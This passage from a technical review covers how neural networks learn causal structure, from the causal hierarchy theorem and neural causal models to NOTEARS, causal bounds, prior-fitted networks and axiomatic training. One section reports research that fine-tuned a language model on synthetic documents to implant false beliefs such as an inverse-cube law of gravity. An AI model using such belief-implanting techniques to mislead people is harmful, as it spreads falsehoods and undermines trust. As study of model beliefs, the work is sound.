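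A lack of correlation doesn't prove a lack of causation either. In another example from the same work, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, and half of all patients recover. These data are equally consistent with a model in which the treatment does nothing and one in which giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

Making the network bigger doesn't get around the hierarchy theorem. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, define a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. They prove that for any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. But they also prove that the hierarchy theorem still applies, so a neural causal model that fits the observations perfectly can still predict the effects of interventions wrongly.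 Networks can therefore represent the right causal model without being able to learn it from observations alone. For example, they can represent both coin models, but training on the records can produce either one.

### What a graph adds to the records

Once someone supplies a graph, observations are often enough to determine the effect of an intervention, so Bareinboim and colleagues don't regard their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. In their invented example, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom found only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others.

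| | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Patients without the symptom | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| All patients, as recorded | 100% | 74.1% | 32.0% |
| All patients, after an intervention | 100% | 25% | 40% |

A network that learns to predict survival from treatment alone arrives at the third row, where the drug looks very effective. The last row gives the survival rates if everyone or no one took the drug. To calculate it from the records, one has to know that the symptom influences the prescription, and that nothing else connects the prescription to a patient's resistance. Patients with the same symptom are then comparable, so one can average the first two rows by population share:

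0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25 with the drug, and
0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.307 ≈ 0.40 without it.

If the drug instead causes the symptom, and no hidden factor affects more than one of the three variables, the third row gives the right answer. Whether the same records count for or against treating everyone therefore depends on the direction of the arrow between the drug and the symptom.

### One network for each variable

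Xia and colleagues build a known graph into a neural causal model by giving each variable its own network, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and random noise. In the drug example, the symptom network receives only noise, the prescription network receives the symptom and noise, and the survival network receives the prescription and noise. Nobody recorded resistance, which affects both symptom and survival, so those two networks share a noise input. Training adjusts all three networks to make the recorded data as probable as possible. To work out what would happen if everyone took the drug, a program replaces the prescription network with the constant 1 and runs the other two.

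The model is guaranteed to follow the graph, since the prescription network, for example, has no input from survival. Xia and colleagues also prove that when the graph is right, some setting of the restricted model's parameters still reproduces the effect of every intervention.

A guaranteed graph does not always guarantee the right answer. If the records omit the symptom as well, all that remains is an arrow from the drug to survival and a hidden common cause of the two. Two sets of networks can then obey this graph, fit the records equally well and disagree about the drug. Xia and colleagues look for such disagreements by training two copies of the model. One copy minimises

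−log p(records) − λ log p(y | do(x)),

which rewards it for making the effect as likely as possible. The other copy has log(1 − p(y | do(x))) in the second term, which rewards the opposite. The weight λ starts high and shrinks during training, so that both copies end up fitting the records. If they still give the same p(y | do(x)), the graph and the records determine it.

With unlimited data and perfect training, this test is always right. In practice the two copies never agree exactly, so the engineer has to choose how small a gap counts as agreement. Xia and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05. The test is unnecessary when no two variables have a hidden common cause, because the graph and the records then determine the effect of every intervention.

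### Equations that run backwards

A normalizing flow is a network that turns random noise into data through an invertible formula, so a program can also recover the noise behind any data point. In a causal normalizing flow, the formula follows the graph. *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) uses

uᵢ = μᵢ + e^(sᵢ) × xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the variable, uᵢ is its noise, and a network computes μᵢ and sᵢ. Masks cut every connection to that network's outputs for xᵢ except those from the direct causes of xᵢ, so this method guarantees the graph too.

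In the weather station example, with altitude as the cause of temperature, suppose the network gives μ = −5 at 1,000 metres and μ = −1.75 at 2,000 metres, and e^s = 0.5 at both. A station at 1,000 metres that measures 12 degrees has u = −5 + 0.5 × 12 = 1, which means it is warmer than usual for its altitude. To calculate what it would have measured at 2,000 metres, the program keeps u = 1 and solves for the temperature, which is (1 + 1.75)/0.5 = 5.5 degrees. This is the three-step calculation of a counterfactual from the first section. Keeping the same u assumes that a station that is warm for one altitude would be equally warm for another, and no measurement can check that.

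Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, show that observations are enough to recover the causal model if the causal order of the variables is given. The full causal graph isn't necessary, because the model can learn during training that an earlier variable has no influence on a later one. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the order is information that the observations lack. The usual design also gives each variable its own independent noise, which assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

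Sometimes the data can even show which variable is the cause. Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is X plus a coin toss worth 0 or 1. Whatever X is, Y has two equally likely values, one apart. But the uncertainty about X depends on Y, since Y = 0 implies X = 0, while Y = 1 leaves X at 0 or 1. The rule "effect = function of the cause + independent noise" therefore fits in only one direction. In *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) prove that simple flows can recover the direction from asymmetries like this one, and they compare how well flows with opposite orders fit the data. The comparison is informative only if the true mechanism has the assumed form. Both orders would fit the two copied coins equally well.

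*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) proves that another flow built around a graph can approximate any structural causal model with that graph. Companies sometimes train a generator to produce artificial data and then choose a policy that does well on those data. The paper also shows that if the generator's training ignores the causal graph, the chosen policy can do much worse than the best one. But the method needs the graph as an input and relies on other programs to discover it.

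### Causal knowledge in the layout and the loss

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery*, build a prediction network in the shape of a causal graph. A program first estimates the graph from the data, and experts then delete arrows they consider invalid and add missing ones. In this causality-informed network, each variable has its own unit and the units keep the order of the graph. The layout guarantees the direction of the arrows, but not that a unit's value matches the variable it stands for. Training only encourages that match, by including the errors at intermediate variables in the loss along with the error at the final one.

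When the loss combines several errors, an update that reduces one can increase another. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1) partly oppose each other. The training program then removes the part of the first gradient that opposes the second, leaving (0.5, 0.5).

Zhang and colleagues report substantially better predictions than competing methods on a range of public data sets, and the experts' corrections to the graph contributed significantly. But these tests measured ordinary prediction, which a graph can improve simply by removing distracting inputs, so the results are weak evidence that the network would correctly predict the effects of interventions.

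Often an expert can't draw the whole graph but knows something about one effect. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) presents CREDO, a method that uses such knowledge. In the paper's example, a network predicts body mass index from calorie intake, miles run and other facts. If the training data contain many fit runners who eat a lot, the network may learn to predict a lower index when calorie intake is higher. CREDO adds a penalty for the difference between the slope of the network's output and the slope the expert expects, which is positive for calories.

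The expert has to say whether the expected slope describes a direct effect or a total one. Owning a dog may lower a person's index, but only because dog owners walk more. The total effect is

∂f/∂dogs + ∂f/∂miles × (extra miles per dog),

where f is the network's prediction. If a dog adds 5 miles a week and each mile lowers the prediction by 0.1, the second term is −0.5 and the first should be zero. A network with −0.5 in both terms would count the benefit of walking twice.

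CREDO uses a penalty, so it encourages the known effect but doesn't guarantee it. In tests on twelve data sets, Kancheti and colleagues found that it brought the learned effects closer to the expected ones without reducing accuracy, and made the networks more accurate on noisy inputs. But the slopes describe how the network's prediction changes when an input changes. A person's actual weight will respond the same way only if the expert is right.

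### "No loops" as a formula

When nobody can supply a graph, a program may have to search for one, and the number of candidates is enormous. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. In 2018 Zheng and colleagues introduced NOTEARS, which replaces the search through separate graphs with gradient descent. The program adjusts a table W whose entry in row i and column j is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, with zero for no arrow. The graph has no loops exactly when

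h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables, W∘W is the table with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr adds up the diagonal.

If M is the squared table, its matrix exponential is the sum I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix. Each diagonal entry of M² adds up the products of squared strengths along two-step routes that return to their starting point, the diagonal of M³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. No entry of M is negative, so these contributions can't cancel. The formula subtracts d, the trace of I, so the result is zero only if no route returns to its start.

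For two variables, let a be the strength of X → Y and b the strength of Y → X. Then M has the rows (0, a²) and (b², 0), and M² is a²b² times the identity. Odd powers of M have only zeros on the diagonal, so

h = 2 × (a²b²/2! + a⁴b⁴/4! + …) = 2cosh(ab) − 2.

This is zero only if a or b is zero, that is, if at least one of the two arrows is missing. The derivatives are

∂h/∂a = 2b sinh(ab) and ∂h/∂b = 2a sinh(ab).

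Since sinh(0) = 0, both derivatives are zero wherever the constraint holds, and they shrink as it gets closer to holding. With a = 1, the derivative with respect to b is 0.2 when b = 0.1, and 0.02 when b = 0.01.

As with the squared penalty in the theatre example, no finite weight removes the violation completely. If the fit to the data pushes b upwards with a constant slope of 0.2, and h has weight L in the loss, the two balance when 2L sinh(b) = 0.2, so b is about 0.1/L. A Lagrange multiplier doesn't solve the problem either, because the multiplier, which settled at 0.2 in the theatre example, would have to grow without limit here. NOTEARS therefore finishes by setting all small strengths to zero, which removes the remaining loops.

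Other formulas for the same rule also have this weakness if they are smooth and never negative, because every graph without loops is then at a minimum of the formula, where the slope is zero.

Fixing the order of the variables avoids the problem. If X comes first, the engineer leaves b out of the model, and no value of a can create a loop. The flows of Khemakhem and colleagues and of Javaloy and colleagues rule out loops this way. But a wrong order excludes the true arrow no matter how much data is used for training, and ten variables have about 3.6 million possible orders. When the variables have reliable dates, the dates give the order. Without dates, NOTEARS at least lets the data influence the choice.

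That influence can mislead, however. The original NOTEARS measures fit by squared error. Suppose X causes Y through Y = X + noise, and X and the noise each have variance 1, so Y has variance 2. With the arrow X → Y, the unexplained variance is 1 for X and 1 for Y, or 2 in total. With the arrow reversed, it is 0.5 for X and 2 for Y, or 2.5 in total, so the program picks the true direction. Recording Y in units ten times as large divides its variance by 100. The totals become 1.01 for the true direction and 0.52 for the false one, so the program now picks the false direction.

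Artificial test data often have variances that grow from cause to effect, which can make such methods look better than they are. Schwabe, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery*, cite this finding and add a similar one for categorical variables. A variable with a few very common values is easier to learn than one whose values are evenly spread, and this difference influenced the direction some methods chose, even though it isn't evidence about causes. The methods at risk were those that make the two directions compete directly during training. Schwabe and colleagues also note that methods like NOTEARS, which use only observations, can at best narrow the choice to a group of graphs that imply the same independences, such as X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z.

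### Bounds on an effect

Records that don't determine an effect may still limit it. In the drug example, if only treatment and survival were recorded, the data would show that 290 of every 1,000 patients took the drug and 215 of those survived. If all 1,000 had taken it, the same 215 would have survived, but the other 710 could all have died or all have survived, so the survival rate would lie between 21.5% and 92.5%. Similar reasoning gives 22.7% to 51.7% if nobody had taken the drug, so its effect lies between −30 and +70 percentage points. The true effect, −15 points, is inside this range. For the coins, the same calculation puts p(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) between 0.5 and 1, with model B at one end and model A at the other.

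For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. Narrowing it requires assumptions about the graph. For example, a hospital might urge randomly chosen patients to take the drug. If the urging affects survival only through the drug, it provides information that ordinary records lack. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument.

*Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* calculates bounds for graphs of this kind, again with one network per variable. The loss is

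misfit to the records + λ × effect.

A positive λ pushes the estimated effect down towards its lower bound, and a negative λ pushes it up. Ideally λ would be almost zero, so that the networks fit the records exactly, but training is unreliable when λ is that small. The researchers instead train with four small values of λ on each side of zero and extend a straight line through the results to λ = 0. A straight line is reasonable if a departure of size m from the records adds km² to the misfit and lowers the effect by sm. The best departure is then m = λs/(2k), which lowers the effect by λs²/(2k), an amount proportional to λ.

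In one example the true range was −0.427 to 0.361, and the method gave −0.430 to 0.363. Without the straight line, it gave −0.450 to 0.388. Across four kinds of task, the method's average error on a bound was between 0.010 and 0.032, compared with 0.037 to 0.191 for two earlier neural methods. A conventional program called Autobounds was exact on the two simplest tasks but stopped at much looser bounds on the hardest one. Autobounds' bounds are proven, but a neural estimate could be slightly too narrow and exclude the true value without warning. The neural method also works only for variables with a limited set of values.

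### Certificates of agreement

Someone who can intervene on the real system can rule out models that observations alone can't. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations. It finds a permitted intervention on which they disagree, carries it out on the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on the results of every permitted intervention below a chosen cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones predict the results of those interventions correctly, including interventions that haven't been tried.

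One intervention is enough to tell the two coin models apart. Suppose both coins show heads. If someone sets X to tails, model A predicts that Y will show tails, while model B predicts that Y will still show heads.

Observation can't replace this step. Suppose two models fit the records but disagree on a share r of the permitted interventions. Any model a learner chooses must then disagree with one of the two on at least a share r/2 of those interventions, and that one may be the true model. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that more observations don't lower this limit.

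They tested the method on image classifiers. Each picture contains three handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other two matters. The right answer is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training pictures, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers changed a single digit or its colour, the networks were wrong in 26% of cases, because they had learned to rely on colour. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, this figure fell to 3%.

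The researchers then examined 18 specially built networks that might respond to colour, shape or a mixture of both. With a medium cost limit, the program needed an average of 13.6 interventions per picture to certify what a network responded to. Its interventions had an average total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random ones. In 1,728 runs where the true description was among the candidates, every certificate was correct.

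A certificate can be false without any warning when none of the candidates is correct. The researchers added a second route for the first digit to three networks, so that setting the unit every candidate relied on had no effect. At a higher cost limit, 97% of the runs that included interventions on that unit ended with a false certificate. The program tests only where the candidates disagree, and they all agreed about that unit. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. A certificate should therefore come with random checks, although these may still miss an error.

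### Finding the variables

Except for the digit classifiers, the models described so far start from a table whose columns are already variables. Photographs and texts have no such columns.

One solution is for people to name the variables. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) combines a network that estimates labelled attributes from an image with a probability model that follows a known causal graph of those attributes. If an expert corrects one attribute, the model updates the attributes that depend on it. For example, if the expert changes "non-smoker" to "smoker", the estimated probability of lung cancer should rise. In earlier designs of this kind, a correction typically left the other attributes unchanged.

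The probability model is guaranteed to be consistent with the graph, but the final estimate multiplies its probabilities with the network's, so the network's errors still affect the result. Chen and Zhao compared the method with five others on five data sets. It did slightly better on most of them when the images were familiar, and substantially better when the images were altered or the correlations changed. The method needs labelled attributes that contain everything relevant to the answer, a causal graph, and no hidden common causes.

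Finding the variables without labels is much harder for a network. Suppose two independent hidden quantities, A and B, determine each image, and both follow the standard bell curve. The mixtures (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, so a network that recovers the mixtures can reach the same loss as one that recovers A and B. But a graph of the mixtures would not help someone who can change A alone, because changing A changes both mixtures.

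Data from different conditions can help. If something changes only A in a second set of images, both mixtures change, but only one quantity changes in the correct description. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) similarly recovers hidden variables by training an invertible network on several data sets, with a separate distribution for each. But it takes the graph of the hidden variables as given, so someone must know how the variables affect each other before the network has found them.

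Text adds the problem that the same words can describe different events. If a newspaper reports that the leading lady "sent her apologies", she may be ill, or she may have quarrelled with the director. A program that turns such reports into a table must choose a value for "ill". If it chooses wrongly, even a model with the correct graph will calculate from the wrong value.

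## Can causal rules be taught through training data instead?

The methods described so far change a network's structure, loss or output. An engineer can instead put the causal rule into the training examples. This has a clear advantage for text, because the examples can be ordinary sentences and nobody has to supply a table of variables first. But gradient descent may find a different rule that fits the same examples.

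### Short chains of causes

Transitivity is the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, taught it to a small transformer by example. A program draws a chain of three to six variables with random names, writes each arrow as a sentence, and adds a question with its answer:

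K causes m4. m4 causes Q. Does K cause Q? Yes.

In some chains the program also reverses each arrow with probability one half. If it reverses the second arrow here, the chain becomes K → m4 ← Q and the answer becomes no. The transformer's 67 million parameters started from random values, so it could not have learned the rule anywhere else. It trained on about 175,000 examples, and the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer.

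Transitivity has exceptions. Suppose one doctor always prescribes one pill and another always prescribes two, and either dose cures the patient. The choice of doctor affects the number of pills, and the number of pills affects recovery, since taking none would leave the patient ill. But the choice of doctor doesn't affect recovery. Vashishtha and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that one variable fails to influence another only when the graph implies it, not because of the particular equations.

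The table gives the share of correct answers on several tests, where guessing scores about 50%. The "mixed" training data contained about 132,000 forward chains and 42,000 chains with randomly reversed arrows. Rotary encoding is a common way to give a transformer the positions of words. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was tested without special training or examples.

| Test | Mixed data, rotary encoding | Mixed data, no position encoding | Forward chains only, rotary encoding | GPT-4 |
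|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chains of 15 variables | 78% | 66% | 79% | 89% |
| Chains of 15 with some arrows reversed | 71% | 73% | 55% | 86% |
| Chains of 6 with all arrows reversed | 98% | 91% | 20% | 92% |
| Branching graphs of 12 variables | 68% | 64% | 62% | 86% |
| Forward chains of 9 with long names | 48% | 69% | 62% | 100% |

The model trained only on forward chains scored 20% on reversed ones, far worse than guessing. In all its training examples, the cause came before the effect in the text, so the rule "the earlier name causes the later one" fitted the data perfectly. That rule gives mostly wrong answers on reversed chains. Language models trained on invented events confused word order with causation in the same way.

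Mixed data removed the confusion, but the 98% is less impressive than it looks because the mixture in the table probably contained thousands of fully reversed chains. Vashishtha and colleagues describe such chains as absent from training, yet they report about 12,000 of them in a similar mixture that reversed arrows in the same way.

The model's training data did not include longer chains or branching graphs. With mixed data and rotary encoding, its accuracy on forward chains fell from 99% with seven variables to 78% with fifteen. A program that follows the arrows makes no errors at any length, and the parity network with a built-in speed limit made none at a million digits. The transformer seems to have learned something that works like transitivity on short chains, but not a step it can repeat indefinitely.

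The test with long names changed only the length of the names, from at most three characters to between eight and ten. The model with rotary encoding then did no better than guessing, even on chains of three variables. The model processes names one character at a time, so long names move the other words further apart, which may have caused the failure. Transitivity does not depend on the length of a name, but nothing in the training data required the model to ignore length.

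### D-separation

D-separation is a rule for reading off from a causal graph whether two variables are independent once certain other variables are known. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z of known variables blocks a path if the path contains either

- a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle variable B is in Z, or
- a collider A → B ← C where neither B nor anything that B affects, directly or indirectly, is in Z.

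The two variables are d-separated given Z if Z blocks every path between them.

Suppose the theatre company cancels its performance (C) whenever the leading lady (L) or the leading man (M) is ill, and tainted food (T) can make both ill. Two paths connect the illnesses, the fork L ← T → M and the collider L → C ← M. If we know nothing else, the collider blocks its path but the fork is open, so her illness is evidence about his. If we know whether the food was bad, both paths are blocked and the illnesses are independent. If we also know that the company cancelled, the collider opens. When the food was good and the performance was cancelled, the man is certainly ill if the lady is well, but his probability of illness is the usual 0.1 if she is ill.

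Vashishtha and colleagues trained a second small model on another 175,000 examples, which asked whether two variables in a chain are d-separated given a set of others. With rotary encoding, it answered 96% of questions correctly on chains of seven variables and 58% on chains of fourteen. On branching graphs, its accuracy was 70% with five variables and 52% with twelve. Training only on chains may partly explain the weaker results on branching graphs. A chain has only one path between any two variables, so the examples never included a case like the theatre company, where one path can be blocked and another open.

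They also further trained Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of data. Its accuracy on the branching graphs rose from about 48%, no better than guessing, to between 67% and 80%. The larger model, already trained on ordinary text, generalised better from the same chains.

The fine-tuned models were then tested on the d-separation questions in CLEAR (an existing test about causal graphs) and on Corr2Cause (an existing test of inferring causes from correlations alone). Both are worded differently from the training examples.

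| Test | Llama before | After d-separation examples | After transitivity examples | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, yes-or-no questions (accuracy) | 60% | 70% | not reported | 63% |
| CLEAR, multiple choice (accuracy) | 33% | 50% | not reported | 37% |
| Corr2Cause (F1 score) | 18 | 20 | 37 | 29 |

The gain on multiple-choice questions suggests that the model learned more than the format of its examples, which all had yes-or-no answers. But the CLEAR scores are all what one would expect from 30 questions of each type. If that was the number, the gain on yes-or-no questions came from three answers. (The paper's introduction gives this gain as 30% to 70%, but its table of results starts from 60%.)

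A small model's F1 score on Corr2Cause doubled after it was trained on examples of transitivity, though only 28% of its positive answers were right. The model therefore learned something it could use elsewhere but remained far from reliable. Reasoning models such as o3-mini later scored about 66 without such training.

### A prior made of random causal models

Training data can also teach a network a whole prior instead of a single rule. A prior-data fitted network is trained on many simulated data sets, each generated by a different randomly drawn model. It takes an entire data set as input, much as a language model takes a text, and predicts a new case without updating its parameters.

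Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, applied this idea to the effects of interventions. Each round of training has five steps.

1. A program draws a structural causal model at random, with its own graph and equations.
2. It simulates a table of observations from that model.
3. It draws the characteristics x of a new case, sets a treatment t to 0 or 1 from outside, and computes the outcome y.
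4. The network receives the table, x and t, and gives a probability distribution for y.
5. Gradient descent changes the parameters to reduce −log q(y | do(t), x, table), where q is the probability the network gave to the simulated outcome.

The network never receives the causal graph. After millions of training rounds, a user can give it a table of real observations and ask what would happen under treatment.

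The two copied coins show why the choice of random models acts as a prior. Suppose the program draws model A, where Y copies X, in half of the rounds and model B, where X copies Y, in the other half. The tables look the same, and the network must predict Y after do(X = 1). Y comes up heads every time in model A and half the time in model B, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts heads with probability 0.75. If the program draws model A in 90% of the rounds, the best prediction is 0.95. The records are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the program drew each model.

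Robertson and colleagues prove that their training minimises the average divergence between the network's prediction and the true result of the intervention. They stress that this average is over the simulated models, and that some causal effects still cannot be computed from observations. For the coins, 0.75 is wrong under both models, but it is the best single summary of the uncertainty.

Do-PFN has only 7.3 million parameters and trained in 48 hours on one graphics card. On six kinds of simulated problem, it predicted the results of interventions significantly better than ordinary prediction methods. One of those methods was a network trained on the same random models to predict observed outcomes instead of interventions, so comparing the two isolates what the simulated interventions contributed. Do-PFN also performed about as well as methods that had the true causal graph. When a hidden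 common cause made the effect impossible to determine, it predicted a suitably wide range of outcomes.

The evidence from real data is more limited. Robertson and colleagues used two real data sets, on smartphone sales and law school grades, but had to simulate the "true" effects from a generally accepted graph. They acknowledge that the method depends critically on whether the random models resemble reality, and that this needs more systematic testing. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) describes such networks as differing mainly in the causal structures their priors allow. Do-PFN's prior is broad enough to include effects that observations cannot determine, whereas a network with a narrower prior gives valid estimates only when the data satisfy its assumptions.

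The same paper uses both outcomes for one patient, with and without the drug, which only a simulator can provide. If each outcome has a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8 this is 0.4, compared with 2 for unrelated patients, so a network can learn the effect from fewer cases. But no real record contains both outcomes, so the correlation comes entirely from the simulator's equations.

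### Predicting text without training on text

*Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) extended the method to sequences. Its Prior-Fitted Language Model has about 300 million parameters and was trained on 150 billion bytes, none of them from a real language. A different random causal model generated each training sequence.

Each of these models has between 8 and 32 hidden variables. A variable's new value depends on its direct causes' earlier values and a little noise. Some variables update at every step, and others only every two, four or more steps. The causal graph can contain loops because every arrow runs forward in time. The program turns each of the first eight variables into a 0 or a 1, and these eight digits make one byte. Since no causal model is repeated, the network can predict the next byte only by inferring the pattern from the bytes so far.

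The network then processed Wikipedia articles in six languages with its parameters fixed. Random guessing gives a loss of eight bits per byte. After a million bytes, the network's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. It also compressed program code to 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 2.40 for gzip, a common compression program. On the binary digits of π, it never did better than guessing. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that it still predicts text less well than ordinary language models.

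This is strong evidence that simulated data can give a network a useful prior for a subject it has never seen, but weak evidence about causality, because every test measured how well the network predicts what comes next and none involved an intervention. The two researchers compared their random causal models with simpler generators, such as random tables of which byte follows which, but only on how closely the samples resemble natural text. They did not compare how well networks learn from the samples, so a non-causal generator with similar statistics might have worked as well.

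### Rewriting the law of gravity

Training a model on claims that contradict what it has learned can show how firmly it holds that knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible false news to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law instead of Newton's inverse-square law. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them.

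After this training, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the false law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The training had changed what the model did in some situations without removing what it had learned before.

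More plausible claims held up much better. The model usually kept to them even when told it had just been trained on something false, or when another model argued against them for four turns. In a similar test with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. Labelling every document as synthetic and false weakened only the obviously false claims.

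The probability that the original model assigned to a claim was a good predictor of whether the training would succeed (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). Earlier learning thus acted like a Bayesian prior, making contrary claims harder to teach but not impossible. Training began to work for most claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and obviously false claims needed more.

Models held false claims less firmly when prompted with them than when trained on them. Prompted models often used a false claim in related tasks but tended to abandon it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned the facts under repeated objections more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

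Slocum and colleagues tested separate facts, not rules of inference, so their results don't show how much training it would take to make a model reject transitivity or accept that effects can precede their causes. A rule that a model uses in many kinds of task may be harder to change. Still, the inverse-square law is about as well established as anything in a model's training data, and training on a comparatively small set of documents displaced it in some tasks.

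### What further training can undo

A model trained by gradient descent can lose a causal rule after far fewer examples than it needed to learn it. Suppose a single parameter z determines the probability p that the model's answer follows the rule, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training example's answer, and the learning rate is 0.1. An example that follows the rule raises z by 0.1 × (1 − p), and one that breaks it lowers z by 0.1 × p. Starting from p = 0.5, the model needs about 10,000 examples of the rule to reach p = 0.999. About 80 contrary examples then bring it back to 0.5, because an example changes z more when the model gives its answer a low probability.

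If training continues on a mix of the two kinds of example, p settles near the share that follow the rule. If 2% of the examples are exceptions or mistakes, the model breaks the rule about 2% of the time. The numbers would differ for a real model, which has many parameters and can learn when the exceptions apply, as the model with two laws of gravity did. But as long as the rule depends on the parameters, further training can change it.

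Training can't undo a causal mask or add an input that a variable's network lacks, because neither restriction depends on a parameter. An engineer would have to change the program to remove them.

A learned rule, however, allows exceptions. A model that has learned transitivity from examples can still learn from patients' records that the choice between the two doctors doesn't affect recovery, whereas a model with transitivity built in would keep predicting an effect.

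## Do larger models make built-in principles unnecessary?

An engineer might do better to train a larger model than to build in a principle, even though a rule that a model learns from examples may fail on unfamiliar cases and further training can remove it. Larger, more general systems have outperformed many systems with carefully built-in knowledge, and larger video models tend to score higher on causal tests, with some exceptions.

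### The Bitter Lesson and the case for richer priors

The best-known argument for scale is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation beat methods based on human knowledge. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. During a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of it, so adding their own knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a longer period, the amount grows enormously, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

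Sutton cites the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied more on massive search than on human understanding of chess. Twenty years later, programs that used search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that engineers should build in only methods that can discover things like space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, rather than ideas about them, because the complexity of such things is endless. He doesn't mention causality, but the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

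The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued the opposite a year earlier, in a paper about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. DeepMind had described AlphaZero as starting from a blank slate. Marcus replied that its engineers had given it the rules of each game, a method for searching possible moves, and a network design suited to a board. He thinks every learning system starts with something built in, and that AI needs a richer set of starting assumptions. His suggestions include objects, paths through space, continuity in space and time, and cause and effect.

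The first half of Marcus's case is hard to dispute. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and some invariances. Large models also need a prior more than small ones do in one respect, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates by fitting a sum of polynomials to noisy points. With fewer polynomials than points, there is one best fit, and a preference for simpler polynomials doesn't change it. With more polynomials than points, many curves pass through every point, and the preference determines which one gradient descent finds. But a wide range of preferences worked well in this example, so a model may need a prior without needing a detailed one.

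AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, also weakened one of Marcus's examples, because it matched AlphaZero while learning to predict the results of moves instead of using the rules to search. Still, in most of Sutton's examples, the methods that lost relied on human strategy, which is often only roughly right. In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) describe a common reply to Sutton, that symmetries and conservation laws in physics are facts about the world rather than rules of thumb. Physics is therefore where built-in knowledge should be most likely to help large models.

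### A rotated molecule

When someone rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the force on each atom turns with it. A network is equivariant if its output always changes with its input in the required way. For a network f that predicts forces from the positions x of the atoms, this means that

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every rotation g. Suppose one atom is at (0, 0, 0) and another at (1, 0, 0), and the network predicts a force of (2, 0, 0) on the first. A quarter turn moves the second atom to (0, 1, 0), so the predicted force should become (0, 2, 0). An ordinary network might predict (0.1, 1.8, 0) instead, because it uses different parameters for the two directions.

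To build the rule in, an engineer can let the network see only the distance r between the atoms and compute the force as

F = s(r) × (x₂ − x₁),

where s is the network's output. A rotation leaves r unchanged and turns x₂ − x₁, so the force turns too, whatever s is. The alternative is data augmentation, in which the training program adds randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the forces rotated to match. The network then has to learn the rule, and may learn it only approximately.

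*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that an image network's size, amount of training data or training recipe can matter more than its design for how well it learns equivariance. But every kind of network tested was less equivariant on new images than on its training images.

### Does the advantage shrink with scale?

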